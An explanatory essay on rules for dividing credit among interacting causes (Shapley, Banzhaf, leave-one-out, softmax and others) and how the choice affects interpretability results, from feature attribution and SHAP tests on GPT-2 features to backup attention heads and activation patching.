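# Dividing credit among interacting causes, and how the choice of rule shapes AI safety findings

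## What an interaction is and the rules for dividing it

Credit attribution means dividing an outcome among its causes. A court does this when two drivers cause one crash, and an accountant does it when splitting the cost of a shared computer system among departments. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, often ask which words in a prompt produced a harmful answer, which parts of a network carried out a computation, or which of several cooperating AI agents caused a task to fail. The result is usually a list of numbers, one per candidate cause, and people act on the largest.

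When causes work separately, it is easy to list what each one contributes. If one pump moves 3 litres a second and another moves 1, the pair moves 4. When causes interact, their combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Two people can lift a piano that neither could lift alone, and a second smoke alarm in the same bedroom adds almost nothing to the first. An experimenter can record the outcome of every combination exactly and still not know how to divide the excess or shortfall among the causes. Dividing it requires a further rule, which somebody has to choose. Most of the available rules come from cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematical economics about how partners in a joint venture should divide their earnings. The best-known rule dates from the early 1950s and is named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

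### The table of outcomes

Here, a cause is any unit that can receive credit or blame, such as an input, a component of a network, a training example or an agent. Rules for dividing credit start from a value function, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of causes present or absent. For two causes A and B, the table has four entries: v(none), v(A), v(B) and v(AB). Each additional cause doubles the number of entries, so ten causes need 1,024 and thirty need more than a billion.

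A researcher also has to define "absent." They can delete a training example and train the model again, but a network that expects a fixed number of inputs will not run with one missing, so they have to put a substitute, called the baseline, in its place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models by how they handle missing inputs, among other things. Some methods substitute zeros, default values or values drawn from the data, while others train a separate model for each combination of inputs, and each approach produces its own table.

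To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the outcome with nothing present is zero. (If it isn't, subtract it from every entry first.) The interaction between A and B is then the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects:

I(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)

Moving the terms around gives

v(AB) = v(A) + v(B) + I(AB)

so the total is always two separate effects plus one interaction. This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about how the causes work. A positive interaction is a synergy: the causes do more together than separately. A negative one is a redundancy, where the causes overlap or can stand in for each other. Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026), in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, stress that the sign follows from the table and is not something the analyst picks. Game theorists know the same quantity as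 the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi.

For larger groups the recipe repeats. The interaction of three causes is their joint effect minus the three separate effects and minus the three pairwise interactions, which works out as

I(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C)

A safe with three locks holds 12 gold coins. Any one or two keys yield nothing, and all three yield 12. Every separate effect is therefore zero, every pairwise interaction is zero, and the three-way interaction is 12. The decomposition also works for neural networks. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) writes a network's output as the sum of its output at the baseline, the separate effect of each input, and the interaction of each group of inputs. The decomposition loses no information, because every entry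 in the original table is a sum of these terms.

Dividing credit involves two decisions that are best kept separate. The first is what to measure, which determines the value function. The second is how to divide the measured total, which determines the splitting rule. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) states that no splitting rule can correct a badly chosen value function.

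### Six splitting rules

All six rules below let each cause keep its own separate effect. They disagree only about the interaction.

The leave-one-out effect is the change in outcome when one cause is removed and all others stay. For A it is

v(AB) − v(B) = v(A) + I(AB)

This rule follows the usual laboratory procedure of removing one component and seeing what breaks. A's effect and B's effect each include the whole interaction I(AB), so the rule counts it twice. Deng and colleagues prove more generally that masking one input at a time credits every member of a group with the group's whole interaction.

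The first-in effect is the effect of adding one cause while all the others are absent. For A it is v(A), and no cause gets credit for the interaction.

The Shapley value averages over orders of arrival. Let the causes join one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes on joining. Then repeat for every possible order and take the mean. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With two causes, A arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half:

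Shapley credit of A = ½ v(A) + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)] = v(A) + ½ I(AB)

With n causes, the change A makes when it joins a particular group of s others is weighted by s!(n−s−1)!/n!, the fraction of orders in which exactly those others come before A. A's credit is the sum of these weighted changes. Dividing each interaction equally among its members gives the same result, so each cause in a three-way interaction gets a third of it.

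The Banzhaf value starts from the same added effects but averages them over subsets of the other causes instead of over orders, giving each subset an equal weight of 1/2^(n−1). In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) trace the value to work by Lionel Penrose in 1946 and show that each of the s causes in an interaction gets 1/2^(s−1) of it. In a pair, each cause gets half, the same as under Shapley. With three causes, each gets a quarter, so a quarter of the interaction is not assigned to any cause.

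Suppose a safe holds 12 coins and opens only when all three of its keys are in their locks. Key A matters only if the other two keys are already in place. Key A arrives last in one third of the possible orders, and the same is true of the other keys, so the Shapley value gives each key 4 coins. Only one of the four subsets of the other two keys contains both, so the Banzhaf value gives each key 3 coins, for a total of 9 out of 12. The leave-one-out effect is 12 for each key, or 36 in all, and the first-in effect is zero for each.

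The last two rules favour causes that do more by themselves. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, study the proportional split, which shares each interaction in the ratio of its members' separate effects:

proportional credit of A = v(A) + I(AB) × v(A) / [v(A) + v(B)]

For a larger group, the denominator is the sum of all its members' separate effects. If those effects are equal, the rule agrees with the Shapley value. Béal and colleagues argue for the rule with the example of farmers who pool plots of unequal size, where the harvest depends on the amount of land and the number of people working it. The proportional split gives each farmer a share of the harvest equal to his share of the land, so if one farmer buys a field from another, their shares of the harvest change to match. The Shapley value for the same farm is a much more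 complicated formula that is harder to interpret. This is a good argument for farms, but it doesn't settle whether a cause's separate effect is a fair guide to its part in a joint effect in a neural network, which has no equivalent of land ownership.

The softmax split also favours the larger cause, but through exponentials:

softmax credit of A = v(A) + I(AB) × e^(v(A)/τ) / [e^(v(A)/τ) + e^(v(B)/τ)]

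Softmax is the standard way in machine learning to turn any list of numbers, including negative ones, into positive shares that sum to one. The temperature τ controls how much the largest number dominates. A very high τ makes the shares nearly equal and brings the rule close to the Shapley value, while a very low τ gives almost the entire interaction to the cause with the larger number.

The closest published rule is that of Riday and colleagues, but it divides one player's standing across the several groups the player belongs to, such as a legislator's standing across two committees. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses softmax division of credit in training, to spread the learning signal for a language model's whole response over the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in it.

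### A synergy and a redundancy

Suppose that fertiliser alone (A) adds 3 tonnes to a harvest, irrigation alone (B) adds 1, and the two together add 10. The interaction is 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. Shapley halves it, giving 3 + 3 = 6 to fertiliser and 1 + 3 = 4 to irrigation. The proportional split divides it three to one, for credits of 7.5 and 2.5. The softmax split at temperature 1 uses weights of e³ (about 20.1) and e¹ (about 2.7), so fertiliser gets 88% of the interaction, for credits of about 8.28 and 1.72. The leave-one-out effects are 9 and 7, which sum to 16 tonnes, 6 more than the actual gain. The first-in effects are 3 and 1, which leave 6 tonnes unexplained.

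All of the rules rank fertiliser first, so any of them can be used to find the leading cause. But the choice of rule matters to someone deciding whether irrigation is worth paying for, because from the same four measurements, one rule credits irrigation with 7 tonnes and another with 1.

Now suppose two pumps feed one pipe that can carry at most 10 litres a second. Pump A alone delivers 10, pump B alone delivers 8, and both together still deliver 10. The interaction is 10 − 10 − 8 = −8, so this time the rules have to divide a deduction.

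| Splitting rule | Synergy: A | Synergy: B | Sum | Redundancy: A | Redundancy: B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 7 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First-in | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Shapley | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Proportional | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5.56 | 4.44 | 10 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 8.28 | 1.72 | 10 | 2.95 | 7.05 | 10 |

Leave-one-out assigns pump B no credit, because A fills the pipe without it. If both pumps could deliver 10, each would have a leave-one-out effect of zero, and an investigator relying on that test would conclude that neither supplies the water.

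The softmax row stands out because it gives pump A less than half the credit of the weaker pump B, even though pump A could do the entire job alone. Softmax shares depend only on the difference between the separate effects, which is 2 in both examples, so pump A again gets 88% of the interaction. Here the interaction is a deduction of 8, so pump A loses 7.05 and drops from 10 to 2.95, while pump B loses only 0.95.

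The softmax split assigns the larger cause more of the interaction, so that cause gains more from a surplus and loses more from an overlap. Below a temperature of about 3.9, the larger pump loses enough to rank below the smaller one. The proportional split also deducts more from the larger pump, 4.44 against 3.56, but when two causes have positive effects, it keeps their credits in the ratio of their separate effects, here 10 to 8, so the ranking stays the same.

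The reversal would make sense if pump B started first and pump A then topped up the last 2 litres. As the temperature falls towards zero, the softmax credits approach 2 for pump A and 8 for pump B, which are the credits for that single order. But the table doesn't show which pump started first.

The Shapley row gives 6 and 4 for both the field and the pipe, although in the field each cause depends heavily on the other and in the pipe pump A works without help. Two causes that added 6 and 4 independently would also get the same scores. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this has to happen. The Shapley value reduces a table of 2^n outcomes to n numbers, so many different tables share the same credits, and nobody can recover the table from the credits alone. Any other rule that returns one number per cause reduces the table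 just as much. Finding out whether two causes cooperate or overlap therefore requires looking at the interaction itself.

### Units, zeros and opposite signs

Suppose one analyst records the numbers in the redundancy example as percentage points of accuracy (10, 8 and 10) and another records them as fractions (0.10, 0.08 and 0.10). At temperature 1, the exponentials of 0.10 and 0.08 are nearly equal, so the softmax split divides the second analyst's overlap almost in half. A gets 0.0596 and B gets 0.0404, or 5.96 and 4.04 points. The second analyst therefore reports that A matters well more than B, while the first, using the same data and formula, reports that B matters more than twice as much as A.

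The other five rules don't have this problem, since multiplying every outcome by 100 multiplies every credit by 100. Riday and colleagues correctly point out that a softmax rule can avoid it too if the analyst rescales the temperature along with the outcomes, but this only helps if every analyst remembers to do it. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem in training, where the size of the quantities inside the softmax varies between responses, so a fixed temperature concentrates credit heavily in some responses and hardly at all in others. For each response, they choose the lowest temperature, no less than 1, that keeps every token's weight under a cap. They also standardise the scores within each response.

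Standardising works less well for a pair of causes, because dividing two numbers by their standard deviation always leaves them the same distance apart. At temperature 1, the larger cause therefore gets 88% of the interaction, whether it is much larger or only slightly larger.

The proportional split doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it is undefined when the separate effects sum to zero, because the formula divides by that sum. This happens when neither cause does anything alone, even if the pair yields 10, and when the separate effects cancel, as with +3 and −3. When the sum is close to zero, the credits can be far larger than the outcome: separate effects of 3 and −2.9 with a joint outcome of 10 give credits of 300 and −290, which still sum to 10. Béal and colleagues avoid these problems by restricting their rule to cases in which every separate effect is nonzero and has the same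 sign. That restriction is reasonable for farmers, who each own some land, but it excludes the safe with three locks and any failure that needs several conditions at once, none of which does harm alone.

If each share is a cause's own score divided by a common number, and one score is positive and the other negative, no choice of that number makes both shares positive. Riday and colleagues give a two-line proof for their own problem, and it also applies here. The first share is positive only if the common number is positive, and the second only if it is negative. Softmax avoids this problem because it uses exponentials, which are always positive. For the pair that does nothing separately and yields 10 together, it gives a sensible split of 5 and 5.

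### Four properties

Arguments about splitting rules usually turn on a short list of axioms, which are properties that a good rule supposedly ought to have. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's original version as three axioms, with the dummy property folded into efficiency. Most later authors list four:

- Efficiency: the credits sum exactly to the total effect.
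- Symmetry: two causes that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same credit.
- Dummy: a cause that never changes the outcome gets no credit.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two separately measured outcomes, each cause's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

Leave-one-out, first-in and Banzhaf fail efficiency, as the sums for the field and the safe show. The proportional and softmax splits fail additivity because their weights change with the outcomes. Only the Shapley value has all four properties, though critics dispute how much that proves.

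### Changing the table instead of the rule

Changing the value function can shift credit just as much, even when the splitting rule stays the same. Il Idrissi and colleagues work through a model whose output is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both inputs average zero across the data and are positively correlated. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, so the output is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

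One way to build the table is to replace an absent input with its average, zero. Then x₁ alone gives 2, x₂ alone gives 1, and the interaction is 2. The Shapley credits are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

Another way is to estimate an absent input from the present one. If we know only that x₁ is 2, we expect x₂ to be about 1, so we predict an output of 5. If we know only that x₂ is 1, we predict 2. If we know neither input, we predict 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry leaves 4.5 for the first input, 1.5 for the second and 4.5 for both. The interaction is now −1.5, and the Shapley credits are 3.75 and 0.75.

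Although the model, the case and the splitting rule were the same both times, the second input lost more than half of its credit and a synergy turned into a redundancy. Riday and colleagues are right that the sign of an interaction follows from the table, but someone had to choose the table. Il Idrissi and colleagues think the credits of 3 and 2 are arguably closer to the model's formula, because they are unaffected by the correlation, which is in the data and not in the model. An analyst who wants to know what each input reveals about the likely output might reasonably prefer the other pair.

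They then call the value function the most important decision and the splitting rule a less important one. That seems right for this model. It is harder to accept for the two pumps, where the table stayed the same and the choice of rule determined which pump ranked higher.

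## Scoring input features: fourteen methods on one function

Feature attribution scores each input to a model, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a prompt, by how much it contributed to a particular output. An auditor might use the scores to check whether a lending model rejected an applicant because of their age. Researchers have invented many attribution methods, most of them based on separate intuitions, and two methods can rank the same inputs to the same model differently.

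Deng and colleagues compared fourteen of these methods. Some rely on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly. Others mask part of the input and record what happens to the output. The rest start at the output and pass credit back through the network, one layer at a time. The paper's main result is a proof that all fourteen compute the same kind of sum:

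credit of an input = weighted separate effects + weighted interactions

The methods differ only in the weights.

The proof starts with a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms such as 5x or 2x²y, with each input measured from its baseline. A term with one input is part of that input's separate effect. A term with several inputs drops to zero if any of them returns to its baseline, so it is part of the interaction among exactly those inputs. The terms that contain exactly the same inputs add up to the interaction that an experimenter would calculate from the table of outcomes. The authors then use each method's formula to work out how much of each term goes to each input.

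The argument requires a smooth function, so it is only approximate for the many networks that have sharp corners. Deng and colleagues also checked seven of the methods numerically on models trained to read handwritten digits. The predicted credits were off by at most 0.16% for simple polynomial models and 2.69% for a small neural network. This was a fairly easy test, because they kept only the first- and second-order terms and used a randomly perturbed copy of the input as the baseline. The higher-order terms could have mattered more with a blank image as the baseline.

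### The study room

Their example is a model that recognises study rooms from three objects, each of which is either in the picture (1) or not (0):

3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

When all three objects are present, the output is 5. The book adds 3 on its own, and the interaction among the three objects adds 2.

The Shapley value gives each object a third of the interaction, so the book gets 3.67 and the desk and lamp get 0.67 each. Removing one input at a time, a method called Occlusion-1, gives 5, 2 and 2. Those credits sum to 9, when the true total is 5, because each object gets the whole interaction. (A diagram in the paper shows half the interaction for this method, but the theorem and the worked example both give all of it.)

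The table shows how each method treats an interaction, and which of the paper's three fairness principles it breaks.

| Methods | What happens to an interaction | Principle broken |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, DeepSHAP | Equal shares | None |
| Integrated gradients, expected gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | Shares in proportion to exponents | None |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Half each to inputs pushing up and inputs pushing down, then by exponent | None |
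| Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference | The whole interaction to every member | Complete allocation |
| Occlusion-patch | The whole interaction to every pixel in a masked patch, even uninvolved ones | Complete allocation, no unrelated inputs |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Shares by exponent, with some credit going to inputs outside the group | No unrelated inputs |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | Only first-order terms count | Low approximation error |

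Gradient×Input, in the last row of the table, gives 5, 2 and 2 in the study room, the same as masking. It multiplies each input by the slope at the actual input, and with the desk and lamp both present, the slope for the book is 3 + 2 = 5. A reader of the table might expect 3, 0 and 0, but the method's formula uses an expansion around the actual input instead of the baseline, and slopes there already include the interactions.

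### What the fairness principles leave open

The three principles are that the credits should account for nearly all of the expansion, that no input should get credit for an effect it played no part in, and that the shares of each effect should add up to exactly that effect. Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three. Deng and colleagues caution that this doesn't make those methods ideal.

The principles don't specify how to divide an interaction, so very different splits satisfy all of them. An analyst could give the whole interaction to the desk, for credits of 3 to the book, 2 to the desk and 0 to the lamp. The proportional split gives 5 to the book and 0 to the desk and lamp, which do nothing by themselves. The methods that satisfy all the principles did somewhat better in two experiments, on predicting how the output changes under perturbation and on locating objects in photographs.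 But those results compare methods by how many principles they satisfy, so they don't help anyone choose among the six.

Integrated gradients illustrates how much the analyst still has to choose. They start at the baseline and move all the inputs together, in a straight line, to their actual values. Each input's score is the average slope of the output with respect to that input along the line, multiplied by the distance the input moved.

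For the function x²y with x = 2, y = 3 and a baseline of zero, the output is 12. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average slope, taken along the straight line from the baseline, by the change in that input. The slope with respect to x averages 4 and x changes by 2, so x gets 8. The slope with respect to y averages 4/3 and y changes by 3, so y gets 4. These credits have the same 2-to-1 ratio as the exponents. The Shapley value gives 6 to each input, because neither changes the output alone and it splits their interaction, here the whole 12, equally.

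Integrated gradients also depends on how the function behaves between the baseline and the actual input, which the table of outcomes doesn't show. The functions x²y, 2xy and ⅔xy² all equal 12 at this point, and all equal zero if either input is zero. Their tables are identical, so the Shapley credits are 6 and 6 for all three. Integrated gradients gives 8 and 4 for the first, 6 and 6 for the second, and 4 and 8 for the third. When the inputs are pixels, the points between the baseline and the actual input are dimmer versions of the image, but they are harder to interpret when the inputs are words, because no sentence contains half a word's meaning.

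*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the Shapley value and integrated gradients in terms of routes from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value averages over all n! routes that switch the n inputs one at a time, while integrated gradients follows the straight route. Among single routes on which no input backtracks, only the straight one treats interchangeable inputs alike and is unaffected by changes in the units of measurement.

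The Shapley value also has both of those properties, so they are no basis for choosing between it and integrated gradients. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists five axioms for each method, four of which are the same. The fifth axiom for the Shapley value is demand monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers its credit if the output never falls as that input rises. The fifth for integrated gradients is proportionality, which means that the credits are proportional to the inputs' values if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs.

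The function (x + y)³ with x = 2 and y = 1 illustrates proportionality. Integrated gradients divides the output of 27 in proportion to the inputs, giving 18 to x and 9 to y. The Shapley value gives 17 to x and 10 to y. The interaction between x and y accounts for 18 of the 27, and integrated gradients gives 10 of that to x and 8 to y.

Deng and colleagues think this makes integrated gradients a poor choice for images, because a white pixel tends to get more of the credit for an interaction than a grey one. They suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) lean towards integrated gradients in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley value gives each input half of the interaction, although small changes in the first input matter far more. Integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of it. Both views seem reasonable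 for the inputs each group had in mind, and the choice depends on whether an input's size or exponent should affect its share.

### Choosing the units

Every method so far assumes a list of inputs, which the analyst has to choose. Zheng and colleagues use the phrase "raining cats and dogs", which a model may recognise as meaning heavy rain only when every part of it is present. If the inputs are words, the Shapley value splits an interaction worth 20 equally among the four words, so "raining" gets 5, the same as "cats". If the inputs are tokens, "raining" becomes "rain" and "-ing", and each of the five tokens gets 4. "Raining" then gets 8 in total, twice as much as "cats".

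Zheng and colleagues blame such conflicts on interactions that include part of a group but not all of it. They propose a score for whole groups, along with tests of whether a model treats a group as one unit. One test measures the share of interaction strength around a group that comes from interactions containing the entire group. For the language model BERT, it gave 0.743 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two. Running this test before grouping inputs is sensible, but two phrases are too few to show how reliable it is.

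But their explanation doesn't cover their own example, where the Shapley value changes from 5 to 8 even though no interaction involves "rain" without "-ing". Their group score is 8 because it gives a group credit according to how many inputs it contains. A word therefore gets more credit if the software that prepares the text splits it into more pieces, which is hard to defend.

The Banzhaf value handles this case better. It gives "raining" 2.5 whether the analyst counts words or tokens, because merging two inputs into one never changes their combined Banzhaf credit. This isn't guaranteed when merging three or more inputs. The credits for the four words also add up to only 10 of the 20.

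The same problem affects ordinary tables of data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues used SHAP, the most popular software for calculating Shapley-based credits, to explain a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person in their census data, age ranked first among the features, with a weight of 0.99. When they sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, age fell to fifth, with a weight of 0.37, although the model stayed the same. Age's rank could change by as many as 20 places. Merging two racial categories could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

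Hwang and colleagues present this as a way for a company to hide discrimination without altering its model or doing anything that looks improper, since analysts routinely sort ages into ranges. The company keeps the splitting rule but changes the value function, so an auditor who only checks that it used SHAP correctly would miss the change.

### When inputs overlap

The efficiency axiom also has critics. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that it undervalues inputs that can stand in for each other. Redundant inputs have to divide a fixed total, so each of them can look unimportant even if it could have produced most of the output alone. Their example has eight inputs, each present (1) or absent (0):

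max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

When all inputs are present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Input 4 supplies the 4 and input 8 supplies the 7, so Chang and colleagues expect input 8 to rank higher. But input 8 has a Shapley value of 2.5, and input 4 has 3.25. Input 8 gets less credit because inputs 5, 6 and 7 could each nearly replace it, whereas the best replacement for input 4 is worth only 1.

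Image classifiers often contain max functions like these. Functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, cause the same problem, because another strong input adds little once the output is near its upper limit.

Chang and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as an input's first-in effect plus a weighted sum of its interactions with every other input. The sum includes a separate interaction for each possible group of the remaining inputs already present. They then replace each negative interaction with zero and call the result "aggregated positive interactions". It equals the Shapley value if no interaction is negative. In the example, it gives 7 to input 8 and 4 to input 4.

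That ranking matches their intuition, but the other credits are less appealing. The example has no positive interactions, so the rule reduces to the first-in effect. The eight credits are 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 7, which sum to 32, although the output is 11. Inputs 5, 6 and 7 all rank above input 4, even though deleting all three would leave the output at 11 and deleting input 4 would lower it to 8.

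The rule's result also depends on whether the analyst records a gain or a loss. Negating every outcome turns every redundancy into a synergy, so the rule discards nothing and returns the Shapley values with their signs reversed. Input 4 then again gets the larger credit in absolute value, 3.25 against 2.5. It is hard to see why measuring a model's error instead of its success should change which input matters more. Chang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that discarding negative interactions could mislead in regression, where a fall in the output may be meaningful.

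Despite these objections, their rule did well in practice. They divided photographs into 400 patches and added the patches back in order of credit until a classifier's output almost matched its output for the full photograph. Their rule needed 203 patches on average, compared with 282 for sampled Shapley values and 343 for integrated gradients. This is an advantage for someone who wants a short list of patches sufficient to reproduce a decision.

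A test that adds patches to an empty image rewards patches that do a lot when few others are present, and their rule gives those patches high credit by design, so a high score on it doesn't show that the credits are more accurate in general. The Shapley value has a known weakness on this kind of test. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that with three or more causes, a value function can be altered so that the best order for adding causes changes while every Shapley value stays the same. The paper traces the problem to linearity, a slightly stronger form of the additivity axiom.

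### Testing SHAP against interventions

Another kind of test starts with everything present and changes one feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applies this test to features inside a language model. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. The autoencoder in this study had 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

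They trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. One was linear and classified 76% of reviews correctly. The other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features and got 74% right. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and Gradient×Input to score each feature's contribution to the probes' output.

To check the scores, the researchers increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared the two rankings of the 116 features with a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

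| Probe and method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, integrated gradients and Gradient×Input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear: the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network: integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network: Gradient×Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The scores weakly predicted the size of an effect and did not predict its direction. With the network probe, the three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence that they have found the features that matter. That seems right, since methods with similar weights will agree whether or not they measure what the researcher wanted to know.

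The splitting rule does not explain all of this. A linear probe has no interactions to divide, which is why the three methods share a row in the table, so the mismatch in that row must come from what the researchers measured. They used SHAP to explain the output of a probe, but used interventions to measure GPT-2's own choice of words. A feature can help a probe recognise sentiment without GPT-2 using it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed made this choice on purpose, because they wanted to learn about the language model, but a low correlation could therefore reflect either a bad attribution method or a probe that works differently from GPT-2.

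Sampling noise may be an even simpler explanation for the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's overall SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activity in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly random. This would explain why the plain weights predicted direction so much better. SHAP scores for individual sentences, which avoid the averaging, also did better. Among the features active in a sentence, these scores had an average correlation of 0.144 with the effects of removing a feature, compared with −0.311 for the overall scores.

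The researchers also tried edits with a known cause. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from random others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. The researchers suspect that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

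Xie and Al-Moubayed adopt a splitting rule when they call the effects of their interventions the ground truth. Setting one feature to zero while the rest stay active measures its leave-one-out effect, which includes every interaction the feature takes part in. Increasing one feature also measures its effect with all the others present. If the leave-one-out effect is the standard, the correct credits for the study room would be 5, 2 and 2, and the Shapley value would be wrong only because it shares the interaction. A rank correlation wouldn't show that error, because the book comes first either way.

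When features are redundant, even their ranking can change. In the example with eight inputs, removing one at a time gives input 4 a score of 3, input 8 a score of 1, and inputs 5, 6 and 7 a score of 0. The rule that Chang and colleagues propose would do badly on this test, although it did well when they added patches to an empty image. If two features each carry enough sentiment to determine GPT-2's choice of word, removing either one changes nothing, so a method that credits both scores worse. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against treating a null result from ablation as evidence that no feature carries the effect.

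## Primary and backup attention heads in GPT-2

Researchers have studied redundancy inside language models most closely in attention heads. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds its output to. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight, called its attention, and passes on a weighted mix of what it reads there. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

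A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a behaviour. Finding one means deciding which of the 144 heads are responsible. Because the heads interact, the answer depends on how the researcher divides their joint effect among them.

### How researchers found the backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a small grammatical task. GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next word. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

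The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced the signal it sends directly to the output with its signal on a sentence about three unrelated people, while the other heads kept their original activity. The score fell sharply for heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right name less likely, and were called negative name movers. In earlier layers, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) steer the name movers away from "John". They depend on several earlier heads that detect that "John" appears twice.

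To check for copies they had missed, the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once. The score dropped by only 5%, far less than it should have if no other heads could do the same job. When they repeated the search in the damaged model, they found other heads writing the name to the output, and labelled the strongest eight "backup name movers". Four of the eight closely resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two copy "John". The finished circuit had 26 heads.

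Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop spares. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top predicted word. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower that word's score, also lowered it less.

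McGrath and colleagues had expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the loss of the layer's direct contribution, since later layers lose an input too. In most layers it did less. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution. (Self-repair can also happen within a single head, because of its softmax, as the next section explains.)

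### Patching in two directions

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher records every component's activity on both. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt but gives one component its activity from the corrupted prompt, to see what breaks. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt but gives one component its activity from the clean prompt, to see what recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

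The difference is easy to see in a table of outcomes. Count a component as present when it has its clean activity and absent when it has its corrupted activity. For a component A and the rest of the network B:

noising effect of A = v(AB) − v(B)

denoising effect of A = v(A) − v(none)

Noising therefore measures a component's leave-one-out effect, and denoising measures its first-in effect. Researchers who choose between them are also choosing a rule for dividing credit, usually without thinking of it that way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a transformer the two effects differ by the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it.

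Suppose a component C switches on only if A and B are both on (an AND gate). In the clean run both are on, so corrupting either switches C off, and noising finds both. In the corrupted run both are off. Restoring only one of them leaves C off, so denoising finds neither.

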